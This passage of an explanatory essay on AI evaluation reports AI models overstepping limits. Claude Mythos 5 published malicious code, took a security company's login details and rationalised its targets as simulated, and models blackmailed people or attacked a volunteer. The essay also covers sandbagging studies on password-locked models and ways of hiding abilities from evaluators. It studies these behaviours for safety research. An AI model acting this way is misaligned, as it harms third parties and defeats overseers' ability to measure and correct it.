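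Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave a first account in July. At first the company thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had kept describing the internet as a simulation. After a longer assessment, published in September, it now thinks the models were reckless and read the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on.

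Its most concerning case involves Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed the program, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. When the researchers showed the evidence piece by piece to other copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the exercise, the model clearly said it was dealing with real systems at only about 1% of its steps.

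The researchers then re-ran parts of the exercises with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, they gave it stronger signs that the internet was real. This raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the stronger signs. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

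The other models responded to different things:

| Model | What it wrote about its target | What reliably stopped it in re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | A flat statement that the system was real |
| An unreleased research model | A replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | A statement in its own reasoning that the system was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A note from the operator forbidding access |

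In the original exercise, the research model stopped when it recognised the real company. That was lucky, because in re-runs from the same point it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. Opus 4.7 took some action against the target in 69% of runs, and in 67% when given extra proof that the target was a real business. A banner saying that outsiders had no permission to enter cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only looked at things without altering them. In the fourth exercise, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up, but the command to do so did not work.

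### Acting on a false belief

A false belief can excuse what someone does and still count against them because of how they came to hold it. Suppose an actor wounds a colleague with a gun he takes for a prop. If he had good reason to trust the props department, this shows almost nothing about how ready he is to shoot people. It shows more if he had noticed the weight of the gun and seen somebody load it, but explained both away as the props department being thorough. Aristotle observed that lawmakers punish people for ignorance that comes from carelessness, because they could have taken care.

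One way to learn what the actor is like is to correct his belief and see whether he puts the gun down. The models in these incidents responded differently to such correction. Opus 4.7 mostly left the target alone once it had clear evidence that it lacked permission, so its main fault was not asking. Mythos 5 changed what it said when the evidence changed but kept acting the same way until the evidence was beyond dispute, so its stated belief explains less of its behaviour than it first seemed to.

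Someone who is unsure whether a gun is loaded also has a reason not to fire it. In one follow-up, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. A decent person who saw a 5% chance of hurting a stranger for the sake of an exercise would at least check. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 why it was going ahead, it lowered its estimate to 2% or less. When questioned this way in cases where it had admitted that real harm was possible, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time.

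Part of this has more innocent explanations. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of re-runs if it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% if it came three steps earlier. Some of the behaviour may therefore come from a tendency to carry on with whatever it has started. Much of its training also took place in simulated settings, which may have made it too quick to assume it was in another simulation. But these tendencies are dispositions too, and dangerous in an agent that works unsupervised for hours. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, so any verdict on what Mythos 5 "really" believed is uncertain.

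### Contrived scenarios and ordinary use

Critics can object that these tests are too artificial to show much about ordinary use. The researchers looked for circumstances in which models would misbehave, and Anthropic admits that it repeatedly rewrote the blackmail scenario to make Claude models do so. Real workplaces usually offer choices other than failure or harm, and they do not put a threat and a compromising secret in the same inbox. A model that completes stories well might use the secret simply because the scenario included it.

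A model may even misbehave to give researchers what they seem to want. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) explains some apparent scheming this way. Its experiments also show how hard it is to make a test convincing. Even when their instructions said they were in real use, the models put the probability that they were in a test at between 15% and 55%. Text in the style of AI researchers raised the probability further.

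Anthropic replied in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had misbehaved more when it said the situation was real, so more realistic tests might produce more misbehaviour. The later results from suppressing models' recognition of tests support this for blackmail but not for hacking exercises, where thinking the situation is fake seems to make harmful actions more likely, as it may have done in Milgram's experiments.

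Anthropic later built simulated versions of the hacking incidents. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that at least some of what it was dealing with was fake. The system running the test was also trying to provoke bad behaviour. The 31% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance that Opus 5 would attack a real company, though the gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is large enough to take seriously.

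A better reply to the critics is that a staged test can show that a disposition exists without showing how often it will matter. That depends on how often the circumstances arise, and some that look contrived do arise. Lynch and colleagues mention a real case that has something in common with the blackmail scenario. An AI agent tried to make a volunteer reverse his rejection of its contribution to a software project by publishing a personal attack on him. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another case in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test for which it had deliberately been given internet access.

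Neither hacking case was ordinary use, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told a model to carry out a cyberattack. Its own tests give some reason to be cautious about that view. In simulated software and data jobs that the models could not finish without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

Evaluators can make staged tests more convincing. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that whether downloadable models recognised a test depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the setting looked. If so, adding more emails to Kyle's inbox would help less than giving Alex a job a company might really give it. But evaluators also have to think of the right circumstances to test. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a test using a hacking exercise that had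 no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. It has since added one and expects other gaps remain.

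## Abilities that have not yet been shown

Even a well-chosen, convincing staged test can miss an ability, because an agent that can do something may not try, or may go about it the wrong way. We have so far defined an ability as what an agent can do if it tries. Philosophers have argued about that definition for more than a century. It now matters in practice because companies decide how to release AI models partly on evidence about what the models cannot do.

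### Doing it if you tried

In 1748 David Hume described freedom as a power to act or not act as one's will determines. In 1912 the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore proposed that someone could have done a thing if they would have done it had they chosen to. Later writers mostly preferred "tried" to "chose", because people do many things without choosing beforehand. The result is the conditional analysis of ability:

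*S is able to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried.*

The conditional analysis of ability, on which a person can do something just when she would succeed if she tried, fits most cases. A healthy adult would stand up if she tried, and would fail if she tried to lift a car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) points out that anyone who rejects the analysis has to explain why it comes so close to the truth.

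Keith Lehrer gave the best-known counterexample in 1968. He imagined being offered a bowl of sweets, including small red ones that he cannot bring himself to touch, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. There is nothing wrong with his hands, so if he had chosen to take a red one, he would have taken it. But he couldn't choose to, so he was unable to take one, even though the analysis implies that he was able. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, mention a similar case of a man in a coma. He would succeed if he tried to take a walk, because he would have to be awake to try, but he can't take a walk. The woman who could never bring herself to inform on a friend is a similar case, although there is nothing wrong with her.

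One could reply that Lehrer's man has the physical ability and lacks only a psychological one. A doctor checking his grip would say that he could pick up a sweet. But our ordinary idea of ability seems to cover both kinds, since a host with only sweets to offer would say that he couldn't eat any, so the counterexample still works.

The analysis also rules out abilities that people have. When a good golfer misses an easy putt, she has tried and failed, but she was surely able to sink it. A healthy man can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and make it abnormal.

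A defender can answer the golf case by distinguishing general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racket and a ball has the specific ability to serve. If she is miles from any court, she has only the general ability. A strong swimmer tied to a chair has the general ability to swim but cannot save the child he sees drowning, which is why nobody would blame him. Perhaps the golfer kept her general ability to sink putts and lacked only the specific ability to sink that one. However, people often say after a miss that the player could have made that very shot, and they seem to be right.

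A simpler account allows a person to have an ability and sometimes fail. The philosopher Romy Jaster holds, roughly, that a person is able to do something if she does it in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. This applies the proportion account of dispositions to abilities. A golfer who would sink 95 out of 100 putts of a given kind has the ability to sink them, even on a day she misses. But the account still counts Lehrer's man as able to take a sweet, since he would presumably take one in nearly every situation in which he managed to intend to. Vetter and Jaster found that accounts of ability based on dispositions have some of the same problems as the conditional analysis.

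### Succeeding by trying something else

Mandelkern and colleagues propose a different revision, on which someone can do A if there is some "practically available" action such that, if they tried to do *that*, they would do A. The healthy man can breathe normally because he would do so if he tried to work on a paper. If a freak gust carried the golfer's shot off course, she could still have made it, because she would have if she had tried to aim further to the right. Lehrer's man may be so phobic that taking a sweet is not practically available to him. If so, he can't take one, even though he would succeed if he tried.

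The account depends on what "practically available" means. Mandelkern and colleagues conclude that an action is normally available only if the person could reasonably decide on it as a way of reaching the goal, which requires knowing that it would work. Suppose Lizzie faces a hundred buttons, one of which wins a prize, and doesn't know which. She can press any of them, and she would win if she pressed the right one, but it would be misleading to say that she is able to win. This is clearer if the buttons are in the cockpit of a falling plane, where one turns on the autopilot and the others ignite the fuel. If the crew asked whether anybody could turn on the autopilot, Lizzie should not volunteer.

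Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, objects that people can have phobias without realising it. A man might reasonably decide to take a red sweet and only then discover that he can't reach for it. Taking the sweet was available to him in the sense defined, and he would have succeeded if he had tried, but he was unable to do it. Kittle thinks this problem arises because the analysis is circular. Trying to do something is just acting with that aim, so asking whether the man can try raises the same question the analysis was supposed to answer. If the availability condition answers it correctly, the condition about what he would do if he tried is unnecessary. Kearl and Wallace (2024), in *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, similarly argue that the best recent accounts take the ability to perform basic actions for granted, and doubt that any conditional account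 will work.

These are strong objections to a definition of ability, but they do much less to undermine trying as evidence of ability. A swimming teacher doesn't need a definition to find out which of her pupils can swim a length, as long as she remembers that a boy who refuses to get into the water hasn't yet shown whether he can.

### What trying means for a language model

A language model may have no will, so it is unclear what trying could be in its case. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer an answer that does not require one. They take the model itself to be the mathematical function that reads a list of word fragments and gives a score to each possible next fragment. Everything else belongs to the background conditions, including the wording of the prompt, the method of choosing a fragment from the scores, and any filter on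 the output. Their analysis is then, in simplified form:

*A model is able to do X if and only if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X whenever it tries to do X.*

A model counts as trying to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. Harding and Sharadin suggest testing this by changing the question. If a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34, we can change 23 to 24 and see whether the answer changes, as it should. We can also ask for "the sum of 23 and 34" and see whether the answer stays the same. A model told to reply 57 to everything would get the original question right, but it would not be trying to add, because changing the numbers would not change its answer. A model told to answer with a random number between 50 and 60 might also say 57, but this would be a coincidence, and a slight rewording could change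 its answer.

Such coincidences have misled researchers. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others, largely by accepting any conclusion that used the same words as the premises. When researchers wrote examples in which this method gave the wrong answer, its scores fell. GPT-4 did well on a set of questions about cause and effect, but had memorised much of it.

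The test with changed questions can also give the wrong result. A model that always gave one more than the correct sum would change its answer when the numbers changed and keep it when only the wording changed. The test would therefore count it as trying to add and failing every time, although it could hardly be off by exactly one every time without being able to add. The full definition avoids this mistake, because "adding and then adding one more" explains the answers better than "adding" does, but an evaluator would first have to think of that explanation. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone can't always settle what a model is trying to do, and suggest that researchers may also have to look inside it.

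### What a failed test shows

On this analysis, an evaluator should find out whether a model tried before counting a failure against its ability. Suppose a model refuses 120 of 200 chemistry questions and answers 72 of the other 80 correctly. It scores 36% overall, but 90% on the questions it attempted. The higher figure is better evidence of what it can do, provided the 80 questions were not just the easy ones. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions about a whole subject when a model tries only a narrow range of questions.

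A genuine attempt that fails is also limited evidence that a model lacks an ability, because it shows only that the model failed in those conditions. An expert on Chinese vases who mistakes a forgery for the real thing in a dim room hasn't lost her expertise. Small changes to a prompt can affect a language model just as much as bad light affects her. According to Harding and Sharadin, giving the model a few solved examples mainly gets it to try the right task, while telling it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries.

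They explain training against harmful requests in the same way. Such training makes a model try much less often to write hate speech, for example, but seems to have little effect on whether it succeeds when it does try, since a clever prompt or a little more training can bring the behaviour back. If a company instead adds a filter that catches every harmful answer, the filtered product can't produce hate speech, but the model inside it keeps the ability, which the filter only masks.

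Lehrer's problem returns if the training works perfectly, so that a model would write hate speech if it tried but no prompt could get it to try. Harding and Sharadin think we would want to say that this model had lost the ability, and they suggest borrowing the idea of practically available actions. An action would be more available to a language model the more probable the model makes the outputs that would amount to doing it. This repair seems sensible, and easier to apply to models than to people, because researchers can calculate the probabilities from the model.

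### Fair comparisons

Giving two models exactly the same prompts may not be a fair way to compare them, as an example of Kittle's shows. Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. We would conclude that neither could do it if we tested both in silence, and that only Mary could if we tested both at a heavy metal concert. Kittle uses the example against Mandelkern and colleagues, who tie general abilities to what a person would do in enough normal situations, because no music is normal for memorising cards.

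Harding and Sharadin would let Mary and Marty each choose the music. Similarly, they think evaluators should compare models by testing each under the conditions in which it does best. But somebody might then find a prompt that contains the answer. The requirement that the model be trying is meant to exclude this, because a model that copies an answer from its prompt is not trying to solve the problem.

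The proposal requires someone to search for each model's best conditions. A company that spends a month improving the prompts for its own model and an afternoon on a rival's will find its own model more capable. The comparison is fair only if the searches are about equally thorough. Sometimes, though, we want to compare models under the same conditions. A hospital that plans to use one fixed prompt should compare the models on that prompt.

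### Bringing out hidden abilities

Evaluators look for conditions that better reveal a model's abilities, which they call elicitation. They may reword the prompt, give the model tools, or train it further on the task. A model might also do badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Its scores would then understate its abilities even if the questions were good.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) measures how well further training recovers hidden abilities. The researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters, small even then, to imitate the poor answers of a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They used the password to see what a model could do, then tried to recover that ability without it.

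For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a correct letter contains far less information than a page of code. Training on one subject often recovered performance on others, even when each had its own password.

The results were worse when good answers were not available. Training on answers from a mediocre model left performance well below what the locked model achieved with the password, however many answers the researchers used. Rewarding the locked model for its own correct answers often worked, but not when it was imitating a model so bad at mathematics that it hardly ever produced a correct solution to reward. The need for good answers is a serious limitation for abilities beyond those of any human expert, since nobody could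 write the demonstrations.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) reports a similar experiment with a more robust way of hiding abilities. On multiple-choice questions, prompting still recovered the hidden abilities, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, did not.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which did worse than they could on some tests unless they received a password. A second team tried to identify those two. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and measuring internal activity, it classified one model correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

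Prompting was particularly misleading. The investigators tried many prompts, including Bible verses, and some that had no connection to the task raised the scores of models that were hiding nothing. One of these models, Yew, was small, but the first team had padded it to look larger. Its repeated mistakes made the investigators suspicious because they expected more from a model of its apparent size, but the mistakes reflected its actual ability.

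Training on a single correct demonstration worked much better. It recovered the full hidden performance of both underperforming models, although the team ran out of time to try it on one of them, called Oak, until the contest was over. However, the same training also improved some of the other models:

| Model and test | Gain from one demonstration | Gain from the password |
|---|---|---|
| Oak, hacking exercises | about 35 points | 13 points |
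| Baobab, advanced science questions | 10 points | nothing hidden |
| Unaltered Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning puzzles | 10 points | nothing hidden |

Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for removing hidden underperformance, but it is less reliable for detecting it.

Greenblatt and colleagues note that further training does not show what a model could do with tools. A model that often makes mistakes in long division may make none with a calculator, and a program that lets it search the web, run code and check its own work can extend its abilities much further. We could say that the model has gained an ability or that the model and its tools together form a more capable system. Harding and Sharadin prefer to call the result a new model when the additions are complex enough. They also distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it, since a beginner might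 write malware with help from a model that couldn't write it alone. People assessing danger have to consider all of these possibilities.

### Ability revealed or ability taught

Oak gained far more from the demonstration than from the password, so the training did more than remove the lock. It may have brought out some further ability or taught Oak something new. Another result was clearly due to teaching. After training on a single winning game of noughts and crosses, most of the models achieved near-perfect scores, because their opponent always played the same way and they could win by repeating the moves. They had learned a sequence of moves rather than how to play the game, as a different opponent would soon have shown.

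We judge whether a person already had an ability by how much teaching they need before they show it. A woman who speaks fluent Finnish after an evening with her old textbook already knew the language, whereas one who needs three years of classes has learned it. Harding and Sharadin apply this test to models. They regard a model after further training as, strictly, a different model, but if very little training is enough to produce an ability, that is indirect evidence that the original model had it.

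By this standard, current models have many abilities that they don't normally show. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half the performance gap between an untuned model and a fully tuned one. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), 29 worked examples of reasoning greatly improved a model with 32 billion parameters, while versions with 1.5 and 7 billion gained little or got worse. Since all three versions were given the same examples, the largest must already have had something the others lacked. That may have been an ability to reason, or just an ability to learn an entirely new method from a few examples.

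Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model takes from its training. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of *p*, that answer costs −log₂ *p* bits, so a one-in-four guess costs 2 bits and a near-certain answer costs almost nothing. The measure is, roughly,

*excess description length = cost of the answers while the model is learning − cost of the answers for the finished model.*

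Suppose two models train on 1,000 questions with four options each. Both start by guessing, which gives a loss of 2 bits per question, and end up giving the correct option a probability of about 93%, which gives a loss of 0.1 bits. The first model reaches this level after five questions. Its total loss during training is 5 × 2 + 995 × 0.1 = 109.5 bits, compared with 100 for the finished model, so it took about 10 bits of information from the training. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 1,000 questions and averages 1.05 bits, for a total of 1,050, so it took about 950 bits. Although both finish with the same score, the first probably had the ability all along. *Bits That Count* (2026) uses this measure and reports that, when training elicits an ability rather than teaching it, a few bits in a single example can often release a large part of a model's maximum performance.

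A small number of bits is good evidence that the training did not supply a large body of skill, but it may still have supplied something essential. A six-digit code contains only about 20 bits, but a burglar who learns it can open a safe he could not open before. Some dangerous tasks may similarly depend on one missing fact.

The distinction between revealing a dangerous ability and creating one hardly matters if anyone can download a model and make it dangerous with 29 examples. It matters more if the company lets outsiders send prompts but not train the model, because they can then use only the abilities that a prompt can reach. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* similarly separates two questions for evaluators: how far people could increase a model's performance by modifying it or adding tools, and whether something in ordinary use could unlock abilities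 that the model did not show in tests.

### Why failure sets no firm limit

One success in suitable conditions can show that a model has an ability, but a failure in some conditions leaves all the others untested. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt would get the model to show it. A reasonable prompt, for them, could ask the model to translate like a professional but could not include a French–English dictionary. There are too many reasonable prompts to try them all, so an evaluator looking for the right one may be in Lizzie's position, with many more than a hundred buttons.

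A single success can also mislead, because it may be luck, as it might have been for Ryle's soldier. Boylan (2019) points out in *Abilities and Success* that if a terrible darts player hits the bullseye by a fluke, it is still tempting to say that he must have been able to, since he did it.

Some limits are certain, such as that a model that can only produce text, and has no tools, can't send an email. For most abilities, however, an evaluator can at best measure how often the method of elicitation works. Suppose researchers hide an ability in 100 models and their method recovers it in 90. They then test a new model that they think has a 50% chance of having the ability, and the method doesn't find it. If the method never reports an ability that isn't there, the probability that the model has it falls to about 9%. If the method had recovered the ability in only 50 of the 100 models, the probability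 would fall only to about 33%. These figures also assume that abilities hidden on purpose are as hard to find as those that nobody hid. Greenblatt and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues both warn that the abilities they hid may have been easier to find.

Some abilities become apparent the first time someone asks for them. Suppose a company gives a new model 4,000 unsolved mathematics problems, each stated in one short prompt, and the model solves 400 of them. Stating an unsolved problem doesn't teach anyone how to solve it, so the model must already have been able to solve those 400, although nothing in its earlier record showed this.

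Nobody writes a long, correct proof by luck, the way a bad darts player eventually hits a bullseye. A computer can also check a proof if it is written in a suitable formal language. A 10% success rate would be terrible for adding two numbers but remarkable for problems that mathematicians had not solved.

The other 3,600 problems would show much less about what the model can't do. If it has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it will probably fail the first time, but it has an 89% chance of solving the problem within ten attempts. A better prompt, more time or a proof-checking program could raise the chance further. When the model fails to solve a problem after one prompt, it is therefore safer to conclude that it hasn't solved the problem yet than that it can't.

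## Self-prediction and evidence from inside the agent

Some acts are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, and the agent may not believe a staged test is real. We can also find out what an agent would do by asking it, or by looking inside it for the basis of its tendency to act that way.

### People's forecasts of their own conduct

Stanley Milgram described his obedience experiment to 110 psychiatrists, students and other adults who didn't know the result, and asked when they themselves would stop. All of them expected to defy the experimenter, most of them by 150 volts. In the first version of the experiment, according to a textbook published by Macmillan, nobody stopped before 300 volts and most went on to 450.

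The forecasters did not take part in the experiment, so we can't say which of them were wrong about themselves. But unless they were very unusual people, most of them must have been. They misjudged others too. The psychiatrists expected only about one person in a thousand to go to 450 volts, so vanity alone can't explain the error. Hardly anyone had seen a situation like this, and the forecasters underestimated how strongly it would affect people in general.

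In more familiar situations, people seem to misjudge mainly themselves. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked why people typically think they are kinder and more generous than their peers. They might overrate themselves or underrate everybody else. Dunning gives figures from two of the experiments in *science behind holier than thou* (2010):

| | Said they would | Expected of their peers | Did |
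|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil in a charity drive | over 80% | about 50% | 43% |
| Vote in a national election | 84% | about 67% | 68% |

Even if every student who bought a daffodil had predicted it, only about half of those who said they would buy one did so.

People can also misjudge which circumstances will affect their behavior, so discounting such forecasts for vanity would not always correct them. ScienceBlog (2001) describes another experiment, in which students were asked how they would divide an easy task and a hard one between themselves and someone else. Many predicted that they would take the hard task, especially if the other person was a ten-year-old girl. Most students who really had to choose took the easy task, and they were just as likely to take it when the other person was the girl. Balcetis, Dunning and Miller (2008), in *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than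 Individualists?*, found that people from collectivist cultures generally predicted their own generosity more accurately than people from individualist ones.

The students' estimates of their peers were accurate, but they would not help a club choose between two candidates for treasurer, because the same estimate applies to both. The club needs to know whether a candidate who promises more will also do more. Candidates' predictions about themselves can be too flattering and still be useful for comparing them, just as scales that read five kilos light still show who is heavier.

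Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, compared individual students' answers with what they later did. Each of 192 students stood in front of two cages wired to a shock machine. In 20 seconds the machine would give a very painful shock to the five mice in one cage, unless the student pressed a button that redirected the shock to the single mouse in the other. No mouse received a shock. Only 16% of the students did not press the button, compared with 34% of a separate group of 83 who only imagined the choice.

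The students had earlier read ten imaginary dilemmas and rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person to save several. Such ratings predicted what people said they would do about the imaginary mice, but not whether students pressed the real button. They did predict how much doubt and discomfort the students felt about the real choice.

Bostyn and colleagues conclude that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour, which Bialek (2019) disputes. The data are too imprecise to settle the question. Higher ratings multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 in the imaginary case and by 1.35 in the real one, but only about 30 students declined to press the real button, so the margin of error around the second figure runs from roughly 0.7 to 2.7. The ratings might therefore predict real choices just as well as imaginary ones. The ten dilemmas also asked what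 was appropriate rather than what the student would do, and a student could think it right to press the button while knowing that she would freeze.

### Asking a language model

Researchers can ask a language model what it would do in a situation, then run it in that situation many times to check the forecast. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) used this method to test whether models have any private knowledge of themselves. If a model does, it should predict its own answers better than a second model trained on the same examples of the first model's behaviour.

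Researchers trained models to predict their own behaviour, using questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" Llama 70B then predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time on new tasks. GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was also better at predicting itself (49.4%) than Llama was at predicting GPT-4o (36.6%). When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, its predictions matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour.

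Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts a feature of its answer by working through the answer internally and reading off the feature. This would explain why the method failed for long answers, such as when a model had to predict the name of the main character in a story. Predictions about how a model would respond to pressure matter more for character than predictions about the second letter of a word, but the models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user questioned it. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

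Other research suggests that models can learn something about their own tendencies without being trained to predict their own behaviour. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as writing insecure computer code, without describing it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that one of these models could then state "The code I write is insecure".

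Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, made versions of GPT-4.1 broadly harmful by training them on wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained them on the right answers to undo the damage. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' measured harmfulness rose from about 0.07 to 0.71 after the first round of training, and they rated their own harmfulness at 0.62. After the second round, their self-rating fell to 0.14, but their measured harmfulness fell only to 0.43. The self-ratings therefore reflected the increase in harmfulness but greatly overstated how much the retraining had reduced it. The measure counts the worst of ten answers to each question, so it exaggerates how harmful a typical answer was, but the original models scored close to zero on the same measure.

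Ordinary models differ much less, and their self-descriptions are poor guides to the differences. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models personality questionnaires and then tasks such as a gambling game with cards. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and only 52% of those ran in the direction that research on people would predict, about what chance would give. Telling the models to be agreeable made them describe themselves as much more agreeable but had little effect on how readily they gave in to a user's opinion. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that people could see stable differences in how guarded the models were, but that the models' own ratings correlated with people's at −0.14.

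Broad traits predict particular acts poorly in people too, so some of the same researchers asked 11 models narrower questions about what they intended to do in a specific task. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.40 between answers and behaviour on three of the four tasks when both were in the same conversation. This is close to the usual figure for people. But when the task came in a separate conversation, the correlation collapsed for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. Models' levels of sycophancy did not carry over from one conversation to the next either, so there may have been no stable tendency to report. Within a conversation, asking may also change how a model behaves, because models that had to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it. A company that questions one copy of a model and deploys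 a fresh copy can't count on that effect.

In the most thorough test so far, *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models, including several leading ones, how often they would do things such as lie under pressure, break a company's rules or cheat on a task. They compared the answers with the results of nine sets of tests. They also asked about capable AI agents in general, to see whether the answers were really about the model giving them.

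| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
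| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models' self-predictions reflect a theory of how AI assistants behave rather than self-knowledge. Like Dunning's students, the models also judged themselves too favourably. Given only a description, they estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general. The models differed widely on some of the tests, so self-knowledge could have improved their predictions. The larger models did not clearly show more of it than the smaller ones.

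These results are compatible with Binder's. A model may be able to run through one short answer internally, but no single answer shows how often it would lie across hundreds of situations. Knowing that would mean knowing a disposition rather than one manifestation of it. Blandfort and Pawar also tried to train four models to have this self-knowledge, using records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at forecasting the behaviour in the records, but the training changed that behaviour, so each model's forecasts partly described how it had behaved before training.

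A dangerous model that knew what it would do could also lie about it. Nearly all models deny that they would do harm, so a denial is hardly any evidence that a model is safe. An admission is stronger evidence that a model is dangerous, because few harmless models would make one.

### Finding a direction for a trait

A language model works by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. In 2025 Runjin Chen and other researchers working with Anthropic published a method for finding persona vectors, which are directions in these activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, followed the method closely to find a vector for altruism in a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B:

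1. They wrote a one-sentence description of altruistic answers.
2. Another model wrote 50 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as giving to charity and helping colleagues.
3. Qwen answered each dilemma several times, sometimes with an instruction to be altruistic and sometimes with an instruction not to be.
4. A third model scored every answer for altruism from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only the pairs in which the first kind of answer scored at least 50 and the second kind scored less.
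5. They averaged the activations over the words of each answer, and subtracted the average for the selfish answers from the average for the altruistic ones.

The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations for answers that show a trait and for answers that show its opposite. Suppose a layer had only two activations instead of thousands. If altruistic answers average (3, 1) and selfish ones (1, 2), the vector is (2, −1). To monitor the model, researchers multiply each activation by the matching number in the vector and add up the results. The altruistic average then scores 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5 and the selfish average scores 0, so a new answer with activations of (2.5, 1), which scores 4, looks fairly altruistic. To make the model more altruistic, they add a multiple of the vector to its activations while it writes, and to suppress the trait they subtract one. *VSPO*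 (2026) notes that researchers have used such vectors to detect changes in a model's personality and to correct them during or after training.

Shifting the model along the altruism vector changed what it did as well as how it wrote. When it had $100 to share with another player, it gave away $15 on average without the vector and up to $55 with it. But pushing the model hard in the selfish direction also made it give more, so the vector is not a simple scale from selfish to generous.

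As Sun and Zhang increased the strength of a vector for forgiveness, the model's answers sounded more forgiving, but its choices became less forgiving in a game about trusting a player who had betrayed it. It wrote about rebuilding confidence step by step and sent cautious sums of about $30. Sun and Zhang had built the vector from answers that sounded forgiving, so it may have captured mainly forgiving language.

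In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied the method to 53 traits in two models. They called a trait "natural" if the model already showed it strongly, "steerable" if adding the vector brought it out, and "intractable" if the method didn't work. One model, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write the evil answers needed to build a vector for evil, so they took the vector from a version that someone else had trained to be less scrupulous and added it to the original. The original's answers then averaged up to 62 out of 100 for evil, although the model still sometimes refused after reasoning about its rules.

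Adding the vector shows that the model can produce such answers, and that a particular change would make it do so. It does not show that the original model had an evil disposition. A drug might make almost any man violent, but that tells us little about how violent he is without it. Zeng and colleagues also did not compare the vector with random ones of the same size, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

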